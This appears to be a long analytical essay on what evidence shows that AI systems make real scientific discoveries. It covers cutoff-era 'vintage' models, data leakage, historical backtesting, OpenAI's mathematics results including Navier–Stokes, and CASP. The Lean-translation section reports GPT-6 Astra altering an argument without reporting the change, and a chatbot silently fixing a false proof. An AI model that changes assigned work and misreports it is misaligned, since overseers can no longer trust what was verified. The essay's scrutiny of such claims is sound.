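The fourth step tests which evidence an AI chooses to ask for, which most benchmarks leave out. Suppose the AI is asked to rediscover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. If it asked for photographs of stars near the Sun during an eclipse, that would show it suspected that gravity bends light, even if it had no theory yet.

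Harel, Stone and their colleagues leave a lot undecided, including the limits on time and computing, who picks the experts and the discoveries, how to keep later knowledge out, and how many discoveries an AI must repeat to pass overall. One success would support only the claim that an AI can repeat some discovery. To support the claim that it can do so reliably, developers might have to train a new model for each discovery's date.

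Failing to repeat a historical discovery is no evidence that an AI can't do a scientist's job, even though proponents of these tests regard the result as clear-cut because the AI either reproduces the breakthrough or doesn't. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström worked out a theory of gravity that Einstein took seriously as a rival to his own, though later observations went against it. An AI that produced Nordström's theory would have done excellent professional physics, but it would fail a test that asked for general relativity. Nearly every physicist working in 1911 would have failed the same test.

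### Hassabis's and Yin's versions

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed giving a machine all human knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it can discover general relativity. The El País column *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes the proposal. The columnist thinks AI's critics would find it very hard to dismiss a machine that succeeded.

Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, proposed seven targets that need much less background. In one, an AI gets a program that gives the position of any planet or star at any moment. It has to work out Kepler's laws and conclude that the planets orbit the Sun. In another, it studies simulations of a vibrating string and has to find the equation

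∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the string's displacement at position x and time t, and c is the speed of the wave. The other targets are the laws of motion, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, an accurate way to solve differential equations numerically, a method of compressing text and a fast method of sorting.

Yin bans training on human knowledge because the discoveries to be repeated are now common knowledge and could appear anywhere in that material. The ban excludes ordinary language models, so the tests don't apply to the systems people are arguing about. Yin also leaves out chemistry, biology and geology, which need physical experiments or offer too few observations.

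Even these narrow tests have problems. The AI isn't supposed to know calculus when it studies the string, but Yin lets it use SymPy, a mathematics program with differentiation built in. For the laws of motion, Yin suggests experimenting in the video game Minecraft, with sample code that puts a stone block in mid-air and checks on it a second later. Stone blocks don't fall in Minecraft, so an AI could report the result correctly and be no closer to discovering Newton's laws.

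Yin writes in one place that an AI qualifies as a scientist if it finishes the test, and in another that passing most of the seven tests would show that research is on the right track. The second conclusion is more reasonable. A pass would be evidence that at least one AI system can find laws in clean, plentiful data, but most scientists' data are neither clean nor plentiful.

### Training a model that stops in 1911

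Suppose a team wants to run Hassabis's test. It needs a capable model that has read nothing written after 1911, and there may not be enough old text to train one. Several groups have trained "vintage" models on old writing alone. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a smaller one, TypewriterLM, and compared several on school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%:

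| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | Modern text | 52% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vintage models, because the questions use modern language and some concern modern topics. When Levine and colleagues compared talkie with an otherwise identical model trained on web pages, removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the difference between the two models. But modern models also do better on questions about the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), talkie's chat version scored 23% on the knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98%.

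More text would help, but scanning software makes many mistakes with old print. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary scans as from text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. Their collection is also mostly in English, while Einstein published in German.

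So far, they have given talkie a much easier task than rediscovering general relativity. They showed it some short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. Its only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

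GPT-1900's developer tried something closer to Einstein's problem. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer trained the model by rewarding it for explaining why nineteenth-century physics couldn't account for observations such as radioactive decay and the light given off by hot objects. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The same series includes *GPT-1905*, whose training text stops just before Einstein's theory of special relativity.

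### Keeping Einstein out of the library

The team running the 1911 test would also have to keep later knowledge out of the training data, because a few pages about Einstein could ruin the test. Luo and colleagues found that their sources sometimes dated a journal by the year it began, so later volumes got through the filter. They traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to this error. The same error in dating a physics journal founded in the 1800s could let in the 1919 eclipse results, which supported general relativity. Talkie also has knowledge of the United Nations, which didn't exist until 1945. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* explains that the developer of GPT-1900 had to train a cleaner version because the standard one's training data included some text from after 1900.

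Modern AI can introduce later knowledge too. Levine and colleagues found that AI transcription is more accurate than older software but tends to insert modern facts. They also used Claude to judge talkie's answers while training talkie to hold conversations. Luo and colleagues were stricter and trained TypewriterLM to answer using only words from old documents, apart from a short list of words like "the".

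It is hard to tell whether such precautions have worked. When Luo and colleagues asked one version of TypewriterLM about historical events, its answers showed some knowledge of 0.6% of those after its cutoff, but of only 20% of those before it, which its training text had more chance to cover. If the model recalls leaked events at the same 20% rate, about 3% of the later events were in its training text. A stronger model might make better use of leaked text, and the larger collection needed to train it would be harder to check.

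### What the question gives away

The team then has to decide what to ask. In 1911 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind that an AI trained to reduce its errors would have attributed the difference to a hidden planet, as astronomers had, because Newton's theory worked so well otherwise. If the testers mention Mercury and say that no such planet exists, they rule out the most tempting wrong answer. Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, so a question that supplied enough of them would test whether the AI can complete a hard exercise, not whether it can make the discovery.

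The Einstein Test proposal warns against hints, but its example for special relativity contains one. The test would ask the AI to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905. It was a consequence of the theory that the AI is supposed to discover. GPT-1900's developer gave it similar help by choosing observations that are now known to contradict the old physics.

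The choice of texts also affects how much help the AI gets. Einstein needed the geometry of curved spaces, which few physicists had studied, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him find it. A paper on that geometry would be a strong hint in a small collection of papers on gravity, but it would hardly stand out among everything published by 1911. The larger collection, however, would include Einstein's own early work linking gravity and acceleration, so the AI would start with part of the problem solved.

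The team could repeat the test with different amounts of help, starting with almost none, and report the least help with which the system succeeded. That would support an autonomy claim as well as an existence claim.

### The model tested is not the model in use

If the 1911 model failed, its makers would learn little about Claude or GPT-6, because a model that does barely better than guessing on school science is unlikely to discover general relativity.

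A pass without leaks or large hints would be much more informative, because it would show that a model trained in this way can make a great discovery without the answer in its training data. It would then be reasonable to expect the same of stronger models built similarly. But nobody could confirm this by giving those models the same test, because their training data includes text about Einstein.

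*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, tests modern models on landmark discoveries rewritten as puzzles without the technical terms. A model may still recognise the idea behind a puzzle, so a correct answer may come from memory. Wolf suggested using a discovery made after the model's training, which avoids this problem, but people may not yet know how important such a discovery is.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest testing AI on either historical discoveries or invented worlds with hidden laws, like the ones ARIA built. They add that if AI did well on these tests but still produced no comparable theory of the real world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complicated for anyone to find that way, or impossible to test with current experiments.

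### Scoring questions against what came next

All scientists have to judge which questions are worth asking, though few overturn a theory. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests this judgment in AI systems with a method that traders use to try out strategies on past prices. A system gets the scientific literature up to a past date and writes research questions, which nobody may change afterwards. For each question, software finds the eight most similar papers from the following years. A judge decides whether those papers answered the question, made progress on it, raised it without resolving it, or didn't address it. The judge also records whether they refuted the assumption behind the question.

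Mao's pilot covered the atmospheres of planets around other stars, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. One question asked whether the surprisingly low amount of water reported on the planet HD 209458 b was real or came from the method of analysis. By 2025 three independent analyses had found a normal amount. The question is weak evidence of foresight by the system, because the system's first draft assumed the low amount was real, and people who knew the later literature rewrote the question before Mao finalized it.

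A larger comparison used an AI judge and had no such case at its centre:

| Source of the questions | Number | Later papers took up | Answered | Assumption refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random earlier findings, put into a template | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Open questions from scientists' review articles | 49 | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Pairs of conflicting papers, put into a template | 125 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
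| Pairs of conflicting papers, worded by GPT-4.1 | 125 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

GPT-4.1's own questions were mostly broad ones about popular topics, and only 5% named a particular planet or other object. Later papers were nearly always related to these questions, but answered them about as rarely as they answered the random ones. The most successful questions came from a simple program that looked for papers disagreeing about, for example, whether a planet's atmosphere contained a certain substance. GPT-4.1 only put each disagreement into words.

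GPT-4.1 was trained on papers from after 2020, so its questions might have drawn on memorized later research. To check for this, Mao repeated the test with four cutoffs from 2010 to 2024, the last close to the end of the model's training data. Later papers answered 14.7% of GPT-4.1's own questions for the three earlier cutoffs and 16.0% for the last, so memory doesn't seem to have raised its score much. Newer models might well generate better questions, since GPT-4.1 is far behind the best models of late 2026.

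The percentages themselves are unreliable. Two human judges independently labelled 90 cases and agreed on fewer than half. Their κ was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Mao gave the AI judge papers retrieved for a different question, it still classified 20% of them as dealing with the question being tested. Mao therefore relies only on comparisons between systems marked by the same judge.

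Historical backtesting can support the narrow claim that one system's questions lead to answers more often than another's in a given field. It doesn't show that those questions were better. The scientists' review articles may have scored lower than the conflicting papers because the questions in the reviews were harder and take more than five years to answer. Other questions have to wait for equipment. Researchers made no progress on one question in the pilot, about carbon dioxide on planets orbiting the star TRAPPIST-1, until a new space telescope was working.

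In August 2026 Mao froze 200 new questions written by models, to be scored in 2031 against papers published from 2027 to 2030. No present model can have read those papers, so leakage won't be a problem. But those that wrote the questions will be long out of date when the scores arrive.

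## Do new discoveries settle the question?

If experts can check an AI's answer to an open question, they can mark it now instead of waiting until 2031. The AI is also much less likely to have copied the answer, because nobody had published it. By late 2026 AI systems had produced hundreds of results like this, a few of them famous. But a correct result doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much help people gave, and companies decide how much of that to publish.

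### The unit distance disproof

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. A grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most mathematicians believed him. In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays fixed as n grows. OpenAI (2026) credits Will Sawin with showing that δ can be 0.014.

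In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplify the proof and give their judgements of it. They start from Erdős's grid, whose points represent the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. If many of these numbers have the same length, many pairs of grid points are that far apart, and rescaling the grid makes that distance one unit.

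A more elaborate number system might give more pairs. The natural way to try this is to pick one system and take larger and larger numbers from it. Sawin explains that this only recovers Erdős's result, whichever system one picks, so mathematicians had little reason to continue. The model instead kept the numbers within a fixed size and made the number system more and more complex. Number theorists already knew how to build suitable sequences of systems, but nobody had used them to solve this problem.

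Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, if a person had written it. He had first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof seemed to him to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He added that he wasn't saying this had happened.

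Gowers then suggested a way to compare the difficulty of proofs. Suppose experts can reconstruct a proof in time t from a string of hints k bits long. Without the hints, they could try all 2^k possible strings, so he takes the difficulty to be roughly 2^k + t for the best choice of hints. "Look for a counterexample" is only one bit, though it deserves extra weight here because hardly anyone doubted Erdős. Two other short hints would be to generalise the grid and to try number systems of increasing complexity. Gowers guessed that the whole string was fairly short, and shorter than the one needed for the best human work on a related Erdős problem.

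If Gowers is right, AI has an advantage on problems where wide reading and patience with unlikely ideas help, and the disproof is weaker evidence of what AI can do on problems that need a long chain of surprises. He didn't expect this to comfort mathematicians for long. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could explain away as easier than they had looked. Less than four months later, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

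His colleagues disagreed about how much the model had contributed. Melanie Matchett Wood thought the experts who wrote the commentary would have found the counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one, but she saw no reason anyone would have done that. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for one and failed, and he warned against calling a completed proof obvious.

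Wood's point makes the model's choice of direction more impressive. OpenAI chose the problem, but according to Arul Shankar, another commentator, the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample. Deciding to doubt what everyone in a field believes is part of a mathematician's work, and the model did that here. People then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the write-up, and Wood complained that the paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier ideas.

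### Hoel's missing control

In *But Dumbo could already fly?* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the writer Erik Hoel accepted the disproof as new knowledge because it met four conditions. It was verifiably true, it was important at least in its own subfield, people had tried to solve the problem and failed, and a general-purpose model had reportedly solved it without help. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm the last condition.

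Hoel objected to the further conclusion that the unnamed model marked a step towards automating mathematics. He argued that OpenAI needed a control, meaning evidence that earlier models couldn't do the same. Otherwise the result might reflect a long search through Erdős problems, an unusually easy problem, or better prompting. The mathematician Xiao Ma then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use, to produce the same disproof. According to Hoel, who read the transcript, the model was told that somebody had already disproved the conjecture, listed a few profound ideas on request, and then developed one of them. He suggested that perhaps the new model's extra training had only removed the need to be told that a solution existed.

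Hoel underestimates the value of that hint. It is first on Gowers's list, and Gowers thought it deserved extra weight because it contradicted what nearly everyone believed. A solver who has the hint also knows that persistence will succeed, which someone stuck on an open problem doesn't know. Whoever chose which of the model's ideas to develop may have given it another hint.

Still, Hoel is right about the missing control, and the same thing happened again in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that an internal version of its Astra model had produced results on ten open problems, finding the solutions with about $2,000 of computing. One result was that nonsofic groups exist. These are algebraic structures that finite permutations can't approximate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*,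 quotes a report that two released models, Sol and Fable, had since proved this too. He concluded that the main barrier to a result is often that nobody has asked a model the right question.

Reproductions like these strengthen the claim that AI can do this kind of mathematics, because the evidence no longer depends on one company's account of a secret model. They also weaken claims about how fast models are improving.

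### What nine per cent means

Daniel Litt, who also commented on the disproof, noticed that mathematicians pick a few questions and try to understand them deeply. The best autonomous AI results, by contrast, have come from running a model through entire lists of problems and keeping the ones it solves.

The number of problems on the list therefore matters. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving any given open problem and its makers try it on 4,000, they have a 98% chance of at least one success. They could truthfully announce that success, and readers could not distinguish their system from one that solves hundreds of the same problems.

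OpenAI reported that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in its release of 6 October 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes these as solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. That is about 9% of the problems posed, which rules out the possibility that OpenAI just got lucky a few times.

The 9% is only a rough success rate, though. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the 372 are "result families", and the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Some families contain partial progress,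 so the share of problems solved outright is lower than 9%. The model may also have solved problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. A few results may be wrong, since not every manuscript has a version that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

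A score of 9% is not poor for open problems, some of which may have no solution that current mathematics can reach. Most mathematicians would be delighted to make publishable progress on one in eleven of the open problems they tried, especially if each took only an afternoon. But no group of mathematicians has tried the same 4,000 problems, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The figure also can't be applied to other lists of problems, because a model might do much better on neglected puzzles than on central questions in a busy field.

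The figure also doesn't show what happened in the other 91% of cases. Wood had raised this problem in May, pointing out that a single success doesn't show how often an AI has wrongly claimed a proof. If the October model reported every failure, a mathematician could work with it easily. If it presented a confident proof every time, there would be about ten bad proofs for every good one. A proof checker can easily filter out the bad ones once somebody has put them in a form it can read, but in battery chemistry each wrong answer might take weeks of laboratory work to rule out.

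Failed attempts also add to the computing required. OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole effort used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family of results. That still seems modest, but it is about ten times the figure OpenAI gave.

OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people did very little between choosing a problem and receiving a proof. But OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the model, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advised treating such statements as unverified until other people can replicate the results. Anyone can check whether the proofs are correct, but his doubt concerns how the model found them.

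### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they do. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a shrinking vortex spins faster without limit while the total energy stays finite.

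OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work in unusual detail. The effort began on 1 September, after staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. They assigned groups of agents to all the open ones and to some easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Staff then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the launch.

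So people made some of the decisions that the head of a research group would make, including putting most of the resources into this problem, and the agents did the mathematics within those decisions. The agents did a great deal of work autonomously, but less than a reader would assume if told only that an AI had solved the problem.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They had learned to add together infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the total breaks down. Their method needed a force too rough to satisfy the Clay rules, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

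Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent a year extending the same approach with Levent Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic but was doing this in his own time. They used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof of breakdown for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had taken its direction from their unpublished work, and whether material they had entered into Codex had contributed. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work before the pair released it, but that it couldn't rule out an indirect effect, because anonymised data from their use of its products might have helped improve its models.

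The similarity between the methods proves little either way, because one would expect it whether or not anything had leaked. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's solution to the full problem followed a method like the pair's. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* recounts that Buckmaster found this suspicious because hardly anyone else was trying that method. But the official problem comes in four versions, two of which allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave different versions to separate groups. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

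The rumour certainly helped, because it suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind, though it contained no mathematics that OpenAI admits to having used. OpenAI then spent several million dollars to find out whether AI could. Ma's prompt had given ChatGPT 5.5 Pro similar but more specific encouragement.

Disputes like this are one reason the physicist and blogger Peter Woit wants mathematicians to adopt a rule from experimental science. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) argues that anyone who obtains a proof with AI agents should publish a detailed account of how they did it, including which agents and training data they used, and what prompts they sent and when. Mossel asks for similar disclosures before anyone treats an AI's discovery as valid. Mathematicians can check a proof without these details, but Woit wants them published so that others can learn the methods and there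 is evidence about who deserves credit. He also suggests that journals might treat a result differently if somebody got it by typing "solve problem X".

This seems the right standard for claims about autonomy. A log would show whether the agents found the decisive idea or received it in a prompt. But it wouldn't settle Buckmaster's question about training, because what a model learned from earlier users doesn't appear in its prompts.

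An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI set up in September asked AI companies for much the same information. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* lists the group's requests, including the model, the prompts and the computing used. In October, OpenAI supplied the number of problems and an average figure for the computing, but still left out the prompts.

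### Two proofs in one release

OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes proof as a paper and as Lean code. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two don't match.

They illustrate the problem with school algebra. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot used the correct one without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Somebody who saw only that the code had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

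In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean code uses m + 5, so it assumes more and proves a weaker bound. The code also uses a different formula and a different argument for an estimate involving the fluid's pressure.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues say the paper's argument needs the same refereeing as any other paper's because Lean hasn't checked it, but they don't say it is wrong.

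The mismatch complicates the question of who did the work. The 10,000 agents ran on OpenAI's internal model, but GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version in a further 17 hours. Where the arguments differ, Astra seems to have done some mathematics of its own when it was supposed to be translating. That is impressive, but it is also a failure to do the assigned job or to report the change. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that people noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking. A mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma has to know which version the computer verified.

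### Enzymes and molecules

Laboratory results raise the same questions about credit, and they are harder to verify. The September 2026 search that found repeats beside an unusual viral enzyme used 950 Claude agents. Some biologists were angry about how Anthropic presented it, according to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026). One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The enzyme was already known, and only the pattern around it was new. Researchers still have to find out what the biological system does, and then whether anyone can put it to use.

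The critics dispute how much the finding matters, and they may well be right. Anthropic compared it to the discoveries behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which invites people to expect similar importance before there is evidence for it. But the easy parts of research are still research, and biologists are paid to do them. By Duede and Friedman's standard, revealing a gap in knowledge is enough for a discovery. To judge how good the agents are at this, we would need to know what happened to the rest of their 19 reports, and how many comparable patterns a few experienced biologists would find in the same database with ordinary software.

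Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one tried something closer to a whole project. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers let the AI choose a promising direction instead of assigning it an experiment. The AI combined the Gemini 4 Argon model with a system that runs Molecule.one's robotic laboratory. It proposed a way to join carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from between them, with all the steps in a single vessel. Drug chemists often need carbon-carbon bonds and usually have to make them in several stages.

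The AI planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and the robots carried them out. Most of the reactions didn't give the intended result. Chemists found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped the AI change the conditions. The project ended after 31 days with 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative.

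A first round of failures is normal in chemistry and no reason to dismiss the project. The chemists' correction matters more, because working out why a reaction fails is some of the most skilled work a chemist does, and here people did at least part of it. The AI might have found the incompatibility by itself with another week and a few hundred more reactions, or it might have gone on varying the wrong things. Only a run without the chemists could show which. Dividing 52 by 384 also doesn't give a proper success rate, because the conditions changed partway through with human help.

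The existence of the compounds is stronger evidence than many of the claims people make for AI in science. Their absence from two catalogues is weaker evidence, because it suggests only that they are new, and a new compound may be of no interest to anyone. If other laboratories start using the method, that will show it is useful.

### Why a theory needs more than a proof

A theorem is a conclusion that follows from assumptions, so once somebody has checked every step of the proof, nothing remains to be tested. A theory of nature also includes the claim that its assumptions hold in the real world, which checking the steps cannot show. The battery chemist could derive a high conductivity from her model of a crystal without making a mistake and still be wrong, because ions in the real crystal don't move as the model assumes.

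The Navier–Stokes result shows the difference. OpenAI's agents proved that the equations, which treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, can stop describing real fluids, which can't move infinitely fast. The agents settled a question about the equations without learning anything new about water.

A physicist writing for Science 2.0 uses general relativity to explain how a theory gains acceptance. The theory accounted for the known shift in Mercury's orbit, which counted in its favour, but physicists wanted a prediction about something nobody had measured. General relativity predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gave, and observations of the 1919 eclipse confirmed this.

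The physicist thinks this distinction matters even more for AI. When a model produces a theory that fits known observations, those observations were probably in its training data, and its developers may have tried many theories before publishing the one that fitted. Publishing a prediction with numbers and margins of error before anyone takes the measurement avoids both problems.

One recent theory hasn't reached that stage. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page paper on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the theory recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. Any serious theory of quantum gravity has to do both, but physicists already believed these results, so they resemble Mercury's orbit more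 than the eclipse. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the work, while the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that he thought the AI had introduced. An experiment could eventually decide between this theory and its rivals, but testing quantum gravity is extremely difficult.

Checking an AI's finding against real-world evidence need not be so expensive. The historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned album of drawings from 1808, held at Yale. In 22 minutes it named a French aristocrat, partly because of a footnote in a 2014 thesis that pointed to little-known archives. Humphries ordered the documents himself and found a diary entry in which the man described drawing Fort St Joseph, which appears in the album. The AI had named him before anyone looked at the diary, which could have proved it wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 provided a rough control, since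 it reached the same name without finding the diary.

### Which claims the cases support

The claim that an AI has made a new discovery is secure in mathematics. The unit distance disproof is the clearest case, because a general-purpose model was given a well-known problem and produced a proof that specialists accepted. In laboratory science, the claim holds for particular stages of the work. One AI identified an undescribed pattern in viral DNA, and another proposed a chemical method that worked after some correction. No case here shows an AI producing a new fundamental theory of nature that has survived a test.

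Only the 722 manuscripts come with something like a success rate across many problems, so they are the main evidence for a claim of reliability. They support only the narrow claim that one unreleased model made progress OpenAI thought worth publishing on about 9% of the problems on a list OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI also measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but that rate is for one problem, which one of its models had already solved. The enzyme search and the chemistry project were single campaigns, and a second campaign might go much better or much worse.

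The strongest evidence for the autonomy claim is the disproof and the manuscripts that came from a single prompt, if OpenAI has described them accurately. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for hours at a time between interventions, but people decided where to concentrate the effort and circulated the best ideas. In the enzyme search, the agents searched the database alone and people did the laboratory work. In the chemistry project, the AI had more freedom to choose what to study than in any of the other cases, but it needed experts to rescue the experiments.

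None of these cases establishes the job claim. The chemistry project comes closest, since it lasted a month and ran from choosing a direction to making the compounds. A chemist who had done this project would now have to find out whether the method works on an industrial scale, help other laboratories that can't reproduce it, and decide whether to spend the next year on it or drop it.

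## What a convincing demonstration would require

The robotic chemistry project is hard to judge partly because nobody said beforehand what would count as success. Protein scientists had a similar problem in the early 1990s and started a contest to address it. The contest's 2020 results persuaded most of them that an AI system had done what they had been attempting for half a century.

### How protein scientists settled an argument

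A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take years, so researchers tried to compute it from the order of the amino acids. By the early 1990s some groups were reporting rapid progress, but their methods did poorly in practice. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning the predictors already knew the shape.

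In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since. Laboratories that have nearly solved a protein's structure give the organisers its amino acid sequence and hold back the structure. Anyone may send in a prediction. Assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures, knowing the teams only by number. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the part of the contest they assess.

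Since the third contest, the main measure has been a score called GDT-TS. The scorer lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The score is the average:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

Percentages of 60, 85, 95 and 100 would give a score of 85. A score of about 20 is little better than random, and 50 means the overall shape is right. The organisers regard a score above 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

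For years nobody came close. The best scores on the hardest proteins were around 40 in 2016 and just over 60 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered with AlphaFold. In 2020, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins. Even on the hardest ones it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60.

The assessors were suspicious. One of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data on a membrane protein that it had failed to interpret for almost a decade. Such data lack some of the information needed to reconstruct a molecule, and a nearly correct model can supply it. The laboratory entered the protein in the contest. Nobody knew the structure, so AlphaFold2 couldn't have copied it, but its model was good enough for the laboratory to solve it. Other groups' models had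 roughly the right shape but too many local errors to be much use.

*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* reports that an assessor introduced this kind of check 14 years earlier, in the seventh contest, as a practical test of usefulness, so it was not designed to make things harder for DeepMind. STFC, a British research body, describes how outside crystallographers applied the check to the models from every group.

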